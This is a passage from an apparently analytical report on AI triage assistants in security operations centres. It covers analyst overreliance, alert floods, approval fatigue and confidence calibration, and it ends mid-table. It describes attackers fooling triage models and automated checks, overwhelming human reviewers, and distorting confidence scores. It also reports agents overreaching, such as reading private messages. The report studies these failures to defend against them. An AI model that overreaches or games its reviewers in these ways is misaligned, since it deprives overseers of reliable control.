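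The alert's effect seemed to depend on how easy the work was to check. It raised detection from 6% to 40% for cover letters and from 10% to 50% for web search results, but only from 8% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9% to 15% for email. These figures are rough because only about 20 people per task saw the alert, but they fit the earlier finding that explanations reduce overtrust when the AI's output is easy to check.

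It's less clear that the warnings made anyone better at telling good output from bad. Every task contained an attack, so the experiment can't show how often people would have reported something unusual without one. The reminder and the alert may have worked partly by making people more willing to say "unsure". The paper also gives two incompatible sets of group sizes, about 100 people per warning in the method description but 183, 60 and 60 in the results. This makes the comparison between warnings less reliable than a clean randomized one.

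The participants weren't SOC analysts either. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and their job was to finish a task rather than look for attacks, whereas an analyst's job is to be suspicious. In the Microsoft trial, professional analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails, which is a better guide to a SOC than 8.6%. But HAT-Lab may be a fair guide to how people treat an AI they regard as a colleague rather than a suspect, and analysts can slip into that attitude too.

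### Did experts do worse?

Li and colleagues say that technical experts were often more susceptible than other people, which they call the "expert's paradox". They attribute this to experts focusing on the quality of the agent's work and assuming that the process behind it is sound.

This is plausible, but the data don't establish it. IT and technical workers scored about three or four points lower under each of the three warnings. Converting the percentages back into counts gives 44 detections in 357 tasks for the technical workers (12.3%) and 84 in 552 for everyone else (15.2%). If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. This calculation treats each person's three tasks as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

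In one coding task, none of the technical workers noticed the attack, compared with 8.1% of the general users. These percentages are consistent with 0 out of 22 people and 3 out of 37, and chance alone would often produce a difference like that. The researchers also steered the coding tasks toward people with relevant experience, so some of the "general users" may have been experienced programmers.

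The paper does report a significant difference by education. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate detected 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education. But an advanced degree in an unrelated field doesn't make someone an expert in software, so this result can't substitute for a test of expertise.

The same numbers suggest that technical workers aren't much better than others at detecting attacks. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about two points better to about seven points worse, so general technical experience seems to give little protection. Confidence doesn't seem to help either. People who rated themselves highly at spotting AI problems detected 8.0% of attacks, against 8.9% for those who didn't, so confidence is a poor basis for a SOC manager to choose reviewers.

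### Remedies and what they cost

The remedies most likely to work make the analyst's judgment depend less on the AI's. They all take time, and the example SOC's ten analysts have 80 hours a day between them. The table compares each remedy with reading only the AI's verdict. The minutes per alert are assumptions, chosen to show the scale of the problem.

| Remedy | Extra time per alert | For the 219 flagged alerts | For the 9,781 closed alerts |
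|---|---|---|---|
| Read the AI's explanation | 15 seconds | 1 hour | 41 hours |
| Trace its claims to their sources | 1 minute | 4 hours | 163 hours |
| Read the original evidence | 2 minutes | 7 hours | 326 hours |
| Check a source the attacker couldn't write | 5 minutes | 18 hours | 815 hours |
| Judge the alert before seeing the verdict | 15 minutes | 55 hours | 2,445 hours |

The team has time for any one of these on the flagged alerts, where nearly all the AI's mistakes are false alarms. On the closed alerts, where the misses are, it has time only for the explanations, and those would take half the working day.

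Explanations are the weakest remedy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

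That experiment did not involve an attacker. In a SOC, the model that writes the explanation has also read the attacker's text, so if the text misled the model, the explanation will probably repeat the error in fluent prose. An explanation is still useful if it includes a claim the analyst can confirm in a few seconds, such as "the sender's domain was registered yesterday".

Records of where each claim came from make such checks faster. A summary could mark every statement with the log field or database it came from, and show whether an outsider could have written that field. Pandey and Bhujang propose something close to this, including a rule that the model must cite specific fields for any benign judgment. They didn't test the proposal, but they found that simpler labels marking untrusted text for the model reduced the attacks' success without stopping them.

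The main advantage of such records is that software can use them too. A SOC could automatically reject any benign verdict that rests only on fields an outsider can write. Engineers would need some weeks to build this check, but it would add almost no work for analysts per alert. A model may still cite a real field that doesn't support its claim, so someone has to check a sample. Citations also don't reveal omissions, so an analyst could confirm every statement in a distorted summary and never learn about the login it left out.

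To catch omissions, an analyst needs to see the original evidence beside the summary. An analyst who opens the email can see what the summary left out, and may notice text that was written for a machine. Analysts in the Microsoft trial spent about two minutes on a whole email, but an intrusion that left traces in thousands of log lines would take much longer to review. In that case, the analyst needs a search tool more than a second window, and has to decide what to search for without relying on the AI's summary. Screenshots, like those in the university SOC, are a simpler option that can confirm a lookup happened, but they cover only the lookups the AI made.

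Analysts may overlook evidence even when it is displayed. Students in Skitka's cockpit experiment often followed a wrong instruction even though the correct reading was on the same screen. A SOC could require analysts to name the deciding piece of evidence before they close an alert. This would add perhaps 20 seconds per alert, but busy analysts might soon start pasting the same phrase every time.

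Original evidence can also be false, as in the phishing email that claimed to be part of a security exercise. Independent evidence, such as a phone call to the employee or a log from a machine the intruder doesn't control, is the only remedy here that directly addresses false evidence. It also does the most to keep the analyst from repeating the AI's errors, because the two no longer rely on the same material. A call will probably take longer than the five minutes in the table if the employee is asleep or on a plane, so it makes sense to reserve this check for alerts where a miss would do serious harm.

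Analysts can also judge the alert before they see the verdict. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea and two others that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Its 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking. Choosing ingredients is very different from triage, but the Microsoft trial suggests the same thing.

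Judging first takes the most analyst time of the remedies because the analyst has to do a full review without the AI's help. It also doesn't work if analysts know that the queue contains only alerts the AI has flagged, because they can infer the hidden verdict. The example SOC could use its 101 spare reviews to check closed alerts, mixing these unlabeled with the 219 flagged ones. Analysts would then have to decide each case on the evidence.

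That would produce disagreements that someone has to settle. If analysts wrongly flagged a third of the closed alerts, as the Microsoft trial's control group did with harmless emails, there would be about 34 disputes a day, or nearly three hours' work at five minutes each. The 320 reviews already fill all 80 hours, so the SOC would have to review about 11 fewer alerts a day.

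## Workload: review time as a limit and a target

The example SOC's ten analysts can review 320 alerts a day, and the AI flags 219, which leaves 101 spare reviews. An attacker can use these up without fooling the AI. Harmless events that look suspicious are enough, such as hundreds of logins with wrong passwords.

Suppose an attacker gets 400 such events flagged in one day. The team then has 619 alerts but can review only 320, so 299 have to wait. With 101 spare reviews a day, the team needs three more days to clear the backlog. If the attacker sends another 400 every day, the backlog keeps growing. The SOC also stops checking the AI's closures, because it had only the spare reviews to use for that.

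The team could instead review all 619 alerts by spending less than eight minutes on each. No alert would wait, but each review would be about half as long.

### One real attack in three queues

If the analysts work a single eight-hour shift, they review 40 alerts an hour. An attacker could trigger 400 decoys as the shift starts and launch a real attack at about the same time. If the AI flags the real attack, how soon an analyst sees that alert depends on how the SOC orders its queue.

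| Queue | Good case for the SOC | Bad case for the SOC |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The real alert arrives before the decoys, and an analyst opens it within minutes | It arrives just after them, behind ten hours of work, and an analyst opens it two hours into the next day's shift |
| By severity | The real alert has a higher rating than the decoys, and an analyst opens it within minutes | The decoys have a higher rating, so it waits until the next day at the earliest, or forever if the flood repeats daily |
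| Grouped | The decoys form four groups of 100, leaving 223 items, and an analyst reaches the real alert that day | The real alert lands in a group with the decoys, and an analyst who opens five of the 401 has about a 1% chance of seeing it |

A first-come, first-served queue is the easiest to exploit, because the attacker only needs good timing. To exploit a severity queue, the attacker has to know what the SOC's tools rate as severe, which is fairly easy to learn if the SOC uses a common product with its default ratings.

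*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) calls this tactic an informational denial-of-service attack. In its example, an attacker repeatedly tries to open a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins raise so many alerts that the operators don't respond to the temperature alert in time. The paper also cites tools that deliberately trigger false alarms by matching a detector's signatures. Earlier researchers had tested these tools on Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system.

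Their proposed defense is a program that learns which categories of alert to make less noticeable, so that operators can finish one inspection before starting another. It cut the risk by up to 20%. In the related model from *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021), risk was lowest when operators deliberately left some alerts unattended. Both results come from simulated operators, so they support protecting operators' attention but are weak evidence of how much it would help a real SOC. The program also relies on the alerts' category labels, which an attacker may be able to influence.

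### Four causes of poor review

Analysts can miss a real attack because the queue is too long or because each item gets too little time. They can also miss one because they haven't seen a real attack in a long time, or because they have approved the same kind of request so often that they click without reading.

A remedy for one of these causes can worsen another. Hiring ten more analysts would double the example SOC's review time, but each analyst would see about one real attack a day instead of two, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. A flood makes all four causes worse. The 400 decoys alone cut the share of flagged alerts that are real from 9% to 3%.

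### Time pressure

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) found that people depend more on an automated aid when they are in a hurry. Participants had to spot targets in a simulated drone mission, and the extra dependence improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and harmed them when it wasn't.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people decided whether two photos showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave their own answer, saw the answer of a facial recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The system helped most at the shortest viewing times, though people using it were still less accurate on average than the system alone. When the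 system was wrong, its answer made people less accurate at every viewing time. Each person saw only six wrong answers, two at each viewing time, so the experiment is better evidence of how much the system helps overall than of how time pressure affects whether people catch its errors.

The order of work also affects how much time pressure hurts performance. Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage, with or without an automated aid. Time pressure hurt the people working without the aid and those who saw its advice before the image, but not those who inspected the image first and then saw the advice. This is another reason to have analysts judge an alert before they see the AI's verdict. However, people working with the aid still mostly did worse than the aid alone.

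*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) describes a later luggage experiment that measured how much of each image people looked at. The 45 novices had to move a small window across the image to uncover it. Those with five seconds per bag detected threats less well than those with ten, and they searched less of the image when the bag contained no threat. The researchers counted a failure to answer in time as "no threat", which may have widened the gap in detection. A SOC applies the same rule if its software closes alerts that nobody reaches.

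All these tasks took seconds and used images, whereas a triage decision takes minutes and draws on several sources. If the effect carries over, it is most dangerous where hurried analysts approve the AI's "benign" verdicts. In a flood of flagged alerts, hurry pushes analysts to accept the AI's "malicious" verdicts, but they also learn to dismiss those verdicts after hundreds of false alarms. None of these experiments shows which effect would be stronger.

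### Long watches

Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, had 24 volunteers watch a simulated network display for 40 minutes without a break. The display listed internet addresses and port numbers, and new entries appeared at the top at regular intervals. Participants had to press a key whenever a new entry exactly matched one already in its column. There were four conditions, with six participants in each.

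| Updates per minute | Updates with a match | Detected in first 10 minutes | Detected in last 10 minutes | Detected overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 96% | 80% | 89% |
| 8 | 5% | 88% | 75% | 89% |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| 16 | 5% | 60% | 44% | 56% |

On average, people detected about 80% of the matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last. Display speed mattered more than time on watch. People detected 89% of matches at the slow rate and 66% at the fast one. The fast display doubled the number of items and halved the time for each, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those two changes.

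The individual rows are unreliable. In the condition with slow updates and rare matches, the drop from 88% to 75% is three more missed matches among six people. The overall decline is more reliable, and Sawyer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found a decline in a similar task. But analysts usually set their own pace and do more varied work than comparing numbers, so they may well stay accurate for longer than half an hour. They might also get worse without noticing, since they rarely learn what they missed.

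### Repeated approval requests

The best data on repeated requests come from AI agents that write code, which may ask their users' permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

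A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

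Anthropic had a stake in this result because it was about to replace human approval with an automated check as the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Part of the drop from 17% to 5% may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 requests were hastier than the rest. Still, the overall rate is so low that these factors probably don't fully explain it.

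Some approval requests give people nothing useful to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents causing problems with files, and human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

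Reducing the number of requests may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the requests for these seven. Another group first set rules for which kinds of action the assistant could take, should ask about or should never take. They got about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of those that overreached.

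That comparison is slightly biased against the rules, because people who chose "never" for a category got no requests in it, which left more of the permissive people in the count. But the rules also stopped fewer overreaching actions overall, about 40%, compared with 60% for people who decided on each action. Perhaps people who had set rules assumed the rules had already dealt with the worst actions.

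None of these people were triaging alerts, but a SOC agent that needs approval each time it locks an account or disconnects a laptop puts analysts in much the same position. A practical lesson is to give analysts fewer and larger decisions to approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, though they may reject many plans over taste rather than because they spotted a danger.

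### How overloaded SOCs are

Davison (2026) reports in *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* that organizations leave an average of 28% of their alerts uninvestigated. The figure comes from the Prophet Security survey of 250 people that Kohgadai also describes. Of the respondents, 60% said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident, and 40% said their organization had disabled or considered disabling detection rules because it couldn't keep up.

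Prophet's earlier survey of 282 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees found that 40% of alerts went uninvestigated, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Emerges as the Hope—and Risk—for Overloaded SOCs*. In that survey, 57% of companies suppressed detection rules to reduce the load. The two samples differ too much to show a trend, but they don't support the headline of Davison's article. Prophet sells AI that investigates alerts, so it benefits if buyers believe their analysts are overwhelmed.

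Attackers have a reason to flood a SOC with false alarms even when they have no attack ready. If the SOC switches off a rule because it raises 400 false alarms a day, a later attack that would have triggered the rule produces no alert.

Companies also add to the load by using AI themselves. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) presents a security vendor's review of 16.9 million alerts from its customers. Only about 73,000 (0.43%) came from employees' AI tools, but the monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. The vendor classed 94.1% of the AI-tool alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02% (about 15 alerts) as real attacks. Coding agents cause much of the noise because they open network tunnels and read stored passwords, as intruders do.

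In the example SOC, 0.43% would be 43 alerts a day. If that number grew by 685% again and the triage assistant flagged all of them, they would need nearly 340 reviews a day, almost as many as the attacker's 400 decoys. This is a worst case, and it extrapolates from the data of a vendor that gains from concern about AI alerts. But a company that deploys coding agents widely could still overload its own SOC without an attacker.

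### Protecting the queue

In *Agentic AI* (2025), the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, lists "Overwhelming Human-in-the-Loop" among 17 threats to AI agents. Attackers may overload reviewers with requests, impose artificial deadlines or hide important information in the interface. They may also introduce inconsistencies until reviewers no longer know what to trust.

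OWASP recommends that organizations rank the review queue by risk, automate low-risk approvals, cap the number of requests and spread the work among reviewers. It gives no test results for these measures. Ranking by risk has the same weakness as the severity queue, because an attacker who can influence the risk score can influence which requests are reviewed first.

Grouping related alerts is probably the most useful defense against a crude flood, since it can turn 400 reviews into a handful. An attacker can make grouping harder by varying the decoys, or can make the real attack resemble the decoys so that it is grouped with them. A SOC can reduce that second risk by separating any alert whose outcome differs from the rest of its group, such as one successful login among 400 failures.

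Limits per source work well if the decoys come from few addresses. Suppose the 400 decoys come from five addresses and the SOC reviews at most 20 alerts per address per day. Then 100 decoys join the usual 219 alerts, and the total of 319 just fits within the SOC's review capacity. If the attacker spreads the decoys across 400 rented addresses, the limit excludes none of them. The limit can also help an attacker who controls one employee's laptop and uses up its 20 reviews before starting the real attack. Alerts over the limit should go into a group that someone still checks.

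A SOC can also reserve capacity for its most valuable systems, such as backups and the servers that control logins. Suppose 40 of the usual 219 flagged alerts concern those systems, and two analysts, with 64 reviews between them, handle these before any others. During the flood, all 40 still get a same-day review. The remaining 280 reviews cover 48% of the other 579 alerts, slightly less than the 52% they could expect if analysts chose at random from the whole queue. The main weakness is that many intrusions start on an ordinary laptop, where the reservation doesn't apply.

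The evidence for rotation and shorter sessions is weaker. Sawyer and colleagues found a decline after 30 minutes but didn't test whether a break or a change of task would prevent it. A five-minute break after every 30 minutes would reduce the example SOC's capacity from 320 reviews to about 274, still enough for the usual 219. Rotating analysts to other necessary work, such as improving detection rules, might lose even less working time. During a flood, though, managers will be tempted to cancel the breaks just when tired analysts are most likely to miss something.

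### Does AI remove the problem?

An AI triage assistant doesn't get tired and can investigate 400 decoys at little extra cost. In the survey that Davison reports, 72% of AI users said the technology had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. In the example SOC, analysts see 19 of the 20 daily attacks with the AI and would see fewer than one without it.

But the analysts are as busy as before, and their load can easily grow. A SOC that can investigate every alert has good reason to turn its disabled rules back on. If that raised the example SOC's volume from 10,000 alerts a day to 15,000, with the same 20 attacks and the same error rates, the AI would flag about 319 a day, which would use up the whole margin without any attacker causing the increase.

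The alerts that reach people may also get harder, because the AI closes the easy ones. If the average review took 22 minutes instead of 15, the usual 219 alerts would fill the entire day. A full investigation takes 75 minutes on average, according to Davison, so ten analysts could complete only 64 a day.

Attackers can overload the AI too. OWASP describes an attacker who feeds a security system inputs that take unusually long to analyze, which delays its response to real threats.

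A SOC could go further and let software do the reviewing. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did as well late in a session as early on. That is good evidence for automated review, but the commands were obviously dangerous and nobody had designed them to fool the check. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks that were meant to fool it, the check still missed 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

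## Confidence displays and their calibration

An analyst with fifteen minutes per alert, or less during a flood of alerts, has to decide which of the AI's verdicts to check more closely. To help, many tools show a confidence score beside each verdict, such as "malicious, 87%". The score helps only if it matches how often such verdicts are correct, and attackers may be able to influence it.

### What calibration means

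Calibration is how closely an AI's stated confidence matches how often its verdicts are right. Suppose the AI gives each alert a score, which is its estimate of the chance that the alert is an attack. The scores are well calibrated if about 1 in 100 of the alerts scored at 1% are attacks, about half of those scored at 50% are, and so on.

A well-calibrated score can be useless for deciding which alerts to check first. A program that gave every alert in the example SOC a score of 0.2% would be perfectly calibrated, because 0.2% of the alerts are attacks. It would also be highly accurate if it closed them all, but analysts couldn't use its scores to rank the alerts. Conversely, a program that scored every attack at 3% and every harmless alert at 2% would rank them perfectly but be poorly calibrated, and an analyst who took the 3% literally would close every attack.

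Calibration also depends on the base rate. In *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026), a study of AI systems that screen web traffic, a score of 90% on data split evenly between attacks and harmless requests corresponds to about a 0.9% chance of an attack when one request in a thousand is an attack. In the example SOC, it would correspond to about 1.8%. A vendor's score can therefore be well calibrated in the vendor's tests but about fifty times too high in a customer's queue.

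### Two measures and a worked example

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score p and the outcome y, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless alert:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts alerts into bins with similar scores. It takes the gap between the average score and the share of attacks in each bin, then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

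ECE = Σ (alerts in bin / n) × |average score in bin − share of attacks in bin|

Lower is better for both. In an example set of ten alerts, three are attacks. The AI scores five alerts at 90%, including all three attacks, and the other five at 10%.

- Brier score = (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.17
- ECE = 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.1 − 0| = 0.20

Now suppose another AI scores all ten alerts at 30%. Its ECE is 0, which is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.21, slightly worse than the first AI's. The Brier score also rewards separating attacks from harmless alerts, which the second AI doesn't do at all.

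Real models can also rank cases well while being poorly calibrated, or the reverse. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) measured ranking by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case (such as an attack) scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3Guard, a safety filter, had an AUROC of 0.968 at spotting prompt injections but was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.474. A small model called Kev was well calibrated when it judged whether documents were relevant to programming questions, with an ECE of 0.051, but its AUROC was only 0.599.

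Both calibration measures look good when attacks are rare. A program that scored every alert in the example SOC at 0% would get 0.002 on both. A SOC learns more by checking how many low-scoring alerts are attacks, since the AI closes those alerts.

### How well calibrated AI models are

Calibration varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst scored 0.367.

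The researchers conclude that the most accurate model isn't the best calibrated, but this is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration are separate. That model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tied for the best Brier score to three decimal places, and the Brier score partly measures accuracy. The five models with Brier scores worse than guessing would get are better evidence, because several of them were reasonably accurate and must have been confident in many wrong answers.

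Smaller models can be much worse calibrated. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. This matters to SOCs that run a small model on their own hardware to keep their logs private.

Part of the problem, according to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), is that language models' stated confidence doesn't follow an internal signal that tracks fairly well whether an answer is correct. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this signal made it much better calibrated. A SOC that rents a model over the internet usually can't make this adjustment because it has no access to the model's internals.

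A newer option is a decision model, which returns a probability instead of writing text. Companies began selling these in September 2026. TypeSafe claims that its decision model, Jev, gives well-calibrated probabilities, but Messoudi and Mansar found that Jev's calibration depended on the task. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.034 on one set of content moderation decisions, 0.185 on prompt injections and 0.29 on the relevance of scientific papers.

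The errors also differ in direction, with some models overconfident and others underconfident. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested such models on the choices that AI agents face. Cloudflare's Clef was 66% confident on average and right 76% of the time. Gemma, a language model whose confidence the researchers read from its word probabilities, was 98% confident and right 79% of the time. An analyst who learned to discount Gemma's confidence would be wrong to discount Clef's.

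*Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Ganiuly and Smaiyl, 2025) likewise found that language models' reliability varied independently of their accuracy. A SOC therefore can't infer a product's calibration from its accuracy or from its calibration on another task.

### How attackers break calibration

Suppose a triage model gives each of 1,000 alerts a 1% chance of being an attack, and ten of them are attacks, so the score is calibrated. An attacker then sends 40 more attacks, crafted to receive the same score. Now 50 of the 1,040 alerts are attacks, a rate of 4.8%, but the display still shows 1%.

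This would barely change the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE). If the SOC's other 9,000 alerts have perfectly calibrated scores, its ECE rises from 0 to about 0.004. The SOC can't compute even that figure unless it discovers that the 40 alerts were attacks.

Relabeling the group as 4.8% wouldn't solve the problem for long. Calibration only works if past frequencies predict future ones, but the attacker decides how many attacks to send and can aim for a different score tomorrow.

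Attackers may not even need to craft misleading inputs, because a model can give a low score to a kind of attack it wasn't trained on. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to recognize several kinds of web attack but not path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside a website's own folder. In each of ten training runs, the model gave between 37% and 60% of the traversal attacks a score below 5%. When its training included traversal, it caught nearly all of the same requests.

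The model still had some ability to recognize these attacks. In its three main runs, it ranked a traversal attack above a harmless request 89% of the time on average. But it had learned the range of scores typical of known attacks, and the new ones fell in the range it had learned for harmless traffic.

Jev and Clef did much better in the same study. Their calibration errors grew by only about 0.02 and 0.03 on the attacks held out of the tuning. But the attacks were public, and the models' developers don't fully disclose their training data, so these attacks may not have been new to either model.

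Other research looks at attacks on the confidence score itself. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) shows that attackers can distort a model's confidence without changing its verdict, so a SOC that watches only for changed verdicts would miss the attack. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that rewording a text slightly without changing its meaning can shift a language model's stated confidence, and that common defenses mostly don't help. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) works toward mathematical limits on how much an attack can worsen calibration. Such limits usually cover only small changes to an input, so they usually wouldn't apply to a phishing email written from scratch.

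### The cost-based threshold

Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't tell an analyst what to do. That depends on the costs of the two errors. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it has an expected cost of p × C(miss), and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Escalating is the cheaper choice when:

p × C(miss) ≥ (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

Solving for p gives the threshold:

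p ≥ C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. An analyst should then escalate an alert that has a 10% chance of being an attack, even though it is probably harmless.

The ten-to-one ratio is common in examples but looks far too low for a SOC. A false alarm takes fifteen minutes of an analyst's time in the example SOC, so under this ratio a missed attack is only as bad as two and a half hours of lost work. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the escalation threshold would be 0.1%. That is half the SOC's base rate, so analysts should escalate even an alert they know nothing about.

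The analysts have time for only 320 reviews a day. The formula assigns the same small penalty to every extra review, but once the queue is full, each new alert displaces another. A SOC at capacity does better to review the alerts with the highest scores, giving extra weight to those where a miss would do the most harm, so good ranking matters more than good calibration.

The formula also assumes that review catches every escalated attack. If analysts catch only half, escalating does half as much good, and the ten-to-one threshold rises from 9.1% to 16.7%.

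Whether the attacker's 40 extra alerts change the right decision also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, a SOC that knew the true rate was 4.8% would still close the whole group. If it is 100 times as bad, the SOC would have escalated the group even at 1%. The false score leads to the wrong choice only if a miss is between about 20 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

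Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied the 0.091 threshold to a standard dataset of network traffic. They trained two simple detection models and compared three rules for turning scores into decisions:

| Escalate if | Misses, logistic regression | False alarms, logistic regression | Misses, random forest | False alarms, random forest |
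|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score is at least 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw score is at least 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated score is at least 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

When each miss counts as ten false alarms, the third rule's weighted error total was 83% lower than the first rule's for one model and 93% lower for the other.

Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated analysts using fixed rules applied by a computer. They present the 70% rule as the behavior of analysts who see a misleading confidence display, and the 9.1% rule as that of analysts who see a good one. They have planned a study with 40 people but haven't run it. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if people followed the rules exactly, but gives no evidence that a display would lead them to do so.

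It also can't show how much calibration helped, because the third rule changed both the scores and the threshold. The much lower threshold probably accounts for most of the improvement. Attacks are also far more common in this dataset than in a SOC's queue, so the results understate the burden of escalating more alerts in practice.

### What confidence displays do to people

The most encouraging experiment comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a simulator, with an automated aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw its confidence, which it kept updating. These pilots had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response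 when it didn't work. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

A triage assistant could likewise update its confidence score as its searches return results. But pilots soon learn when they have made a wrong decision, while security analysts often don't. Attackers may also try to fool the triage assistant, a problem the icing aid didn't face.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had less success. They asked 72 people online to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age and occupation. Participants made a prediction and could then switch to the AI's. Some were shown the AI's confidence for each case, written as "correct 8 times out of 10", and these figures were well calibrated.

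People who saw the AI's confidence figures switched to its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who didn't see the figures. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so when the AI was unsure, their own judgment was no better than the AI's. Explanations of the AI's predictions had no clear effect, though only nine people saw them.

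Low confidence is therefore useful to an analyst only if the analyst can do something the AI couldn't, such as call an employee. Even that may not be enough, since some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had a relevant fact that the AI lacked, and having it made no significant difference.

An AI's stated certainty can also influence people more than it should. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which high certainty from the AI raised people's confidence in their decisions by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Whether the AI's advice was correct affected their confidence about half as much. Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. An attacker who can raise the AI's stated certainty may therefore make the analyst more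 certain too.

### Words, numbers and finer detail

A display can express uncertainty in words ("probably harmless") or in numbers. According to research cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people prefer to give uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. The paper adds that words prompt intuitive reactions and numbers prompt more deliberate reasoning. Numbers are also easier to check in a SOC. A manager can test whether 5% of the alerts given a 5% chance of being attacks really were attacks, but would have to decide what "probably" means before testing it.

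Small changes in wording may also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarizes an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. In signal detection terms, hedging changed their threshold for accepting answers but not their discrimination between right and wrong ones.

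Villavicencio and colleagues then tested how detailed the display should be. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, with answers from a language model that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw it for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Links clicked per question |
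|---|---|---|---|
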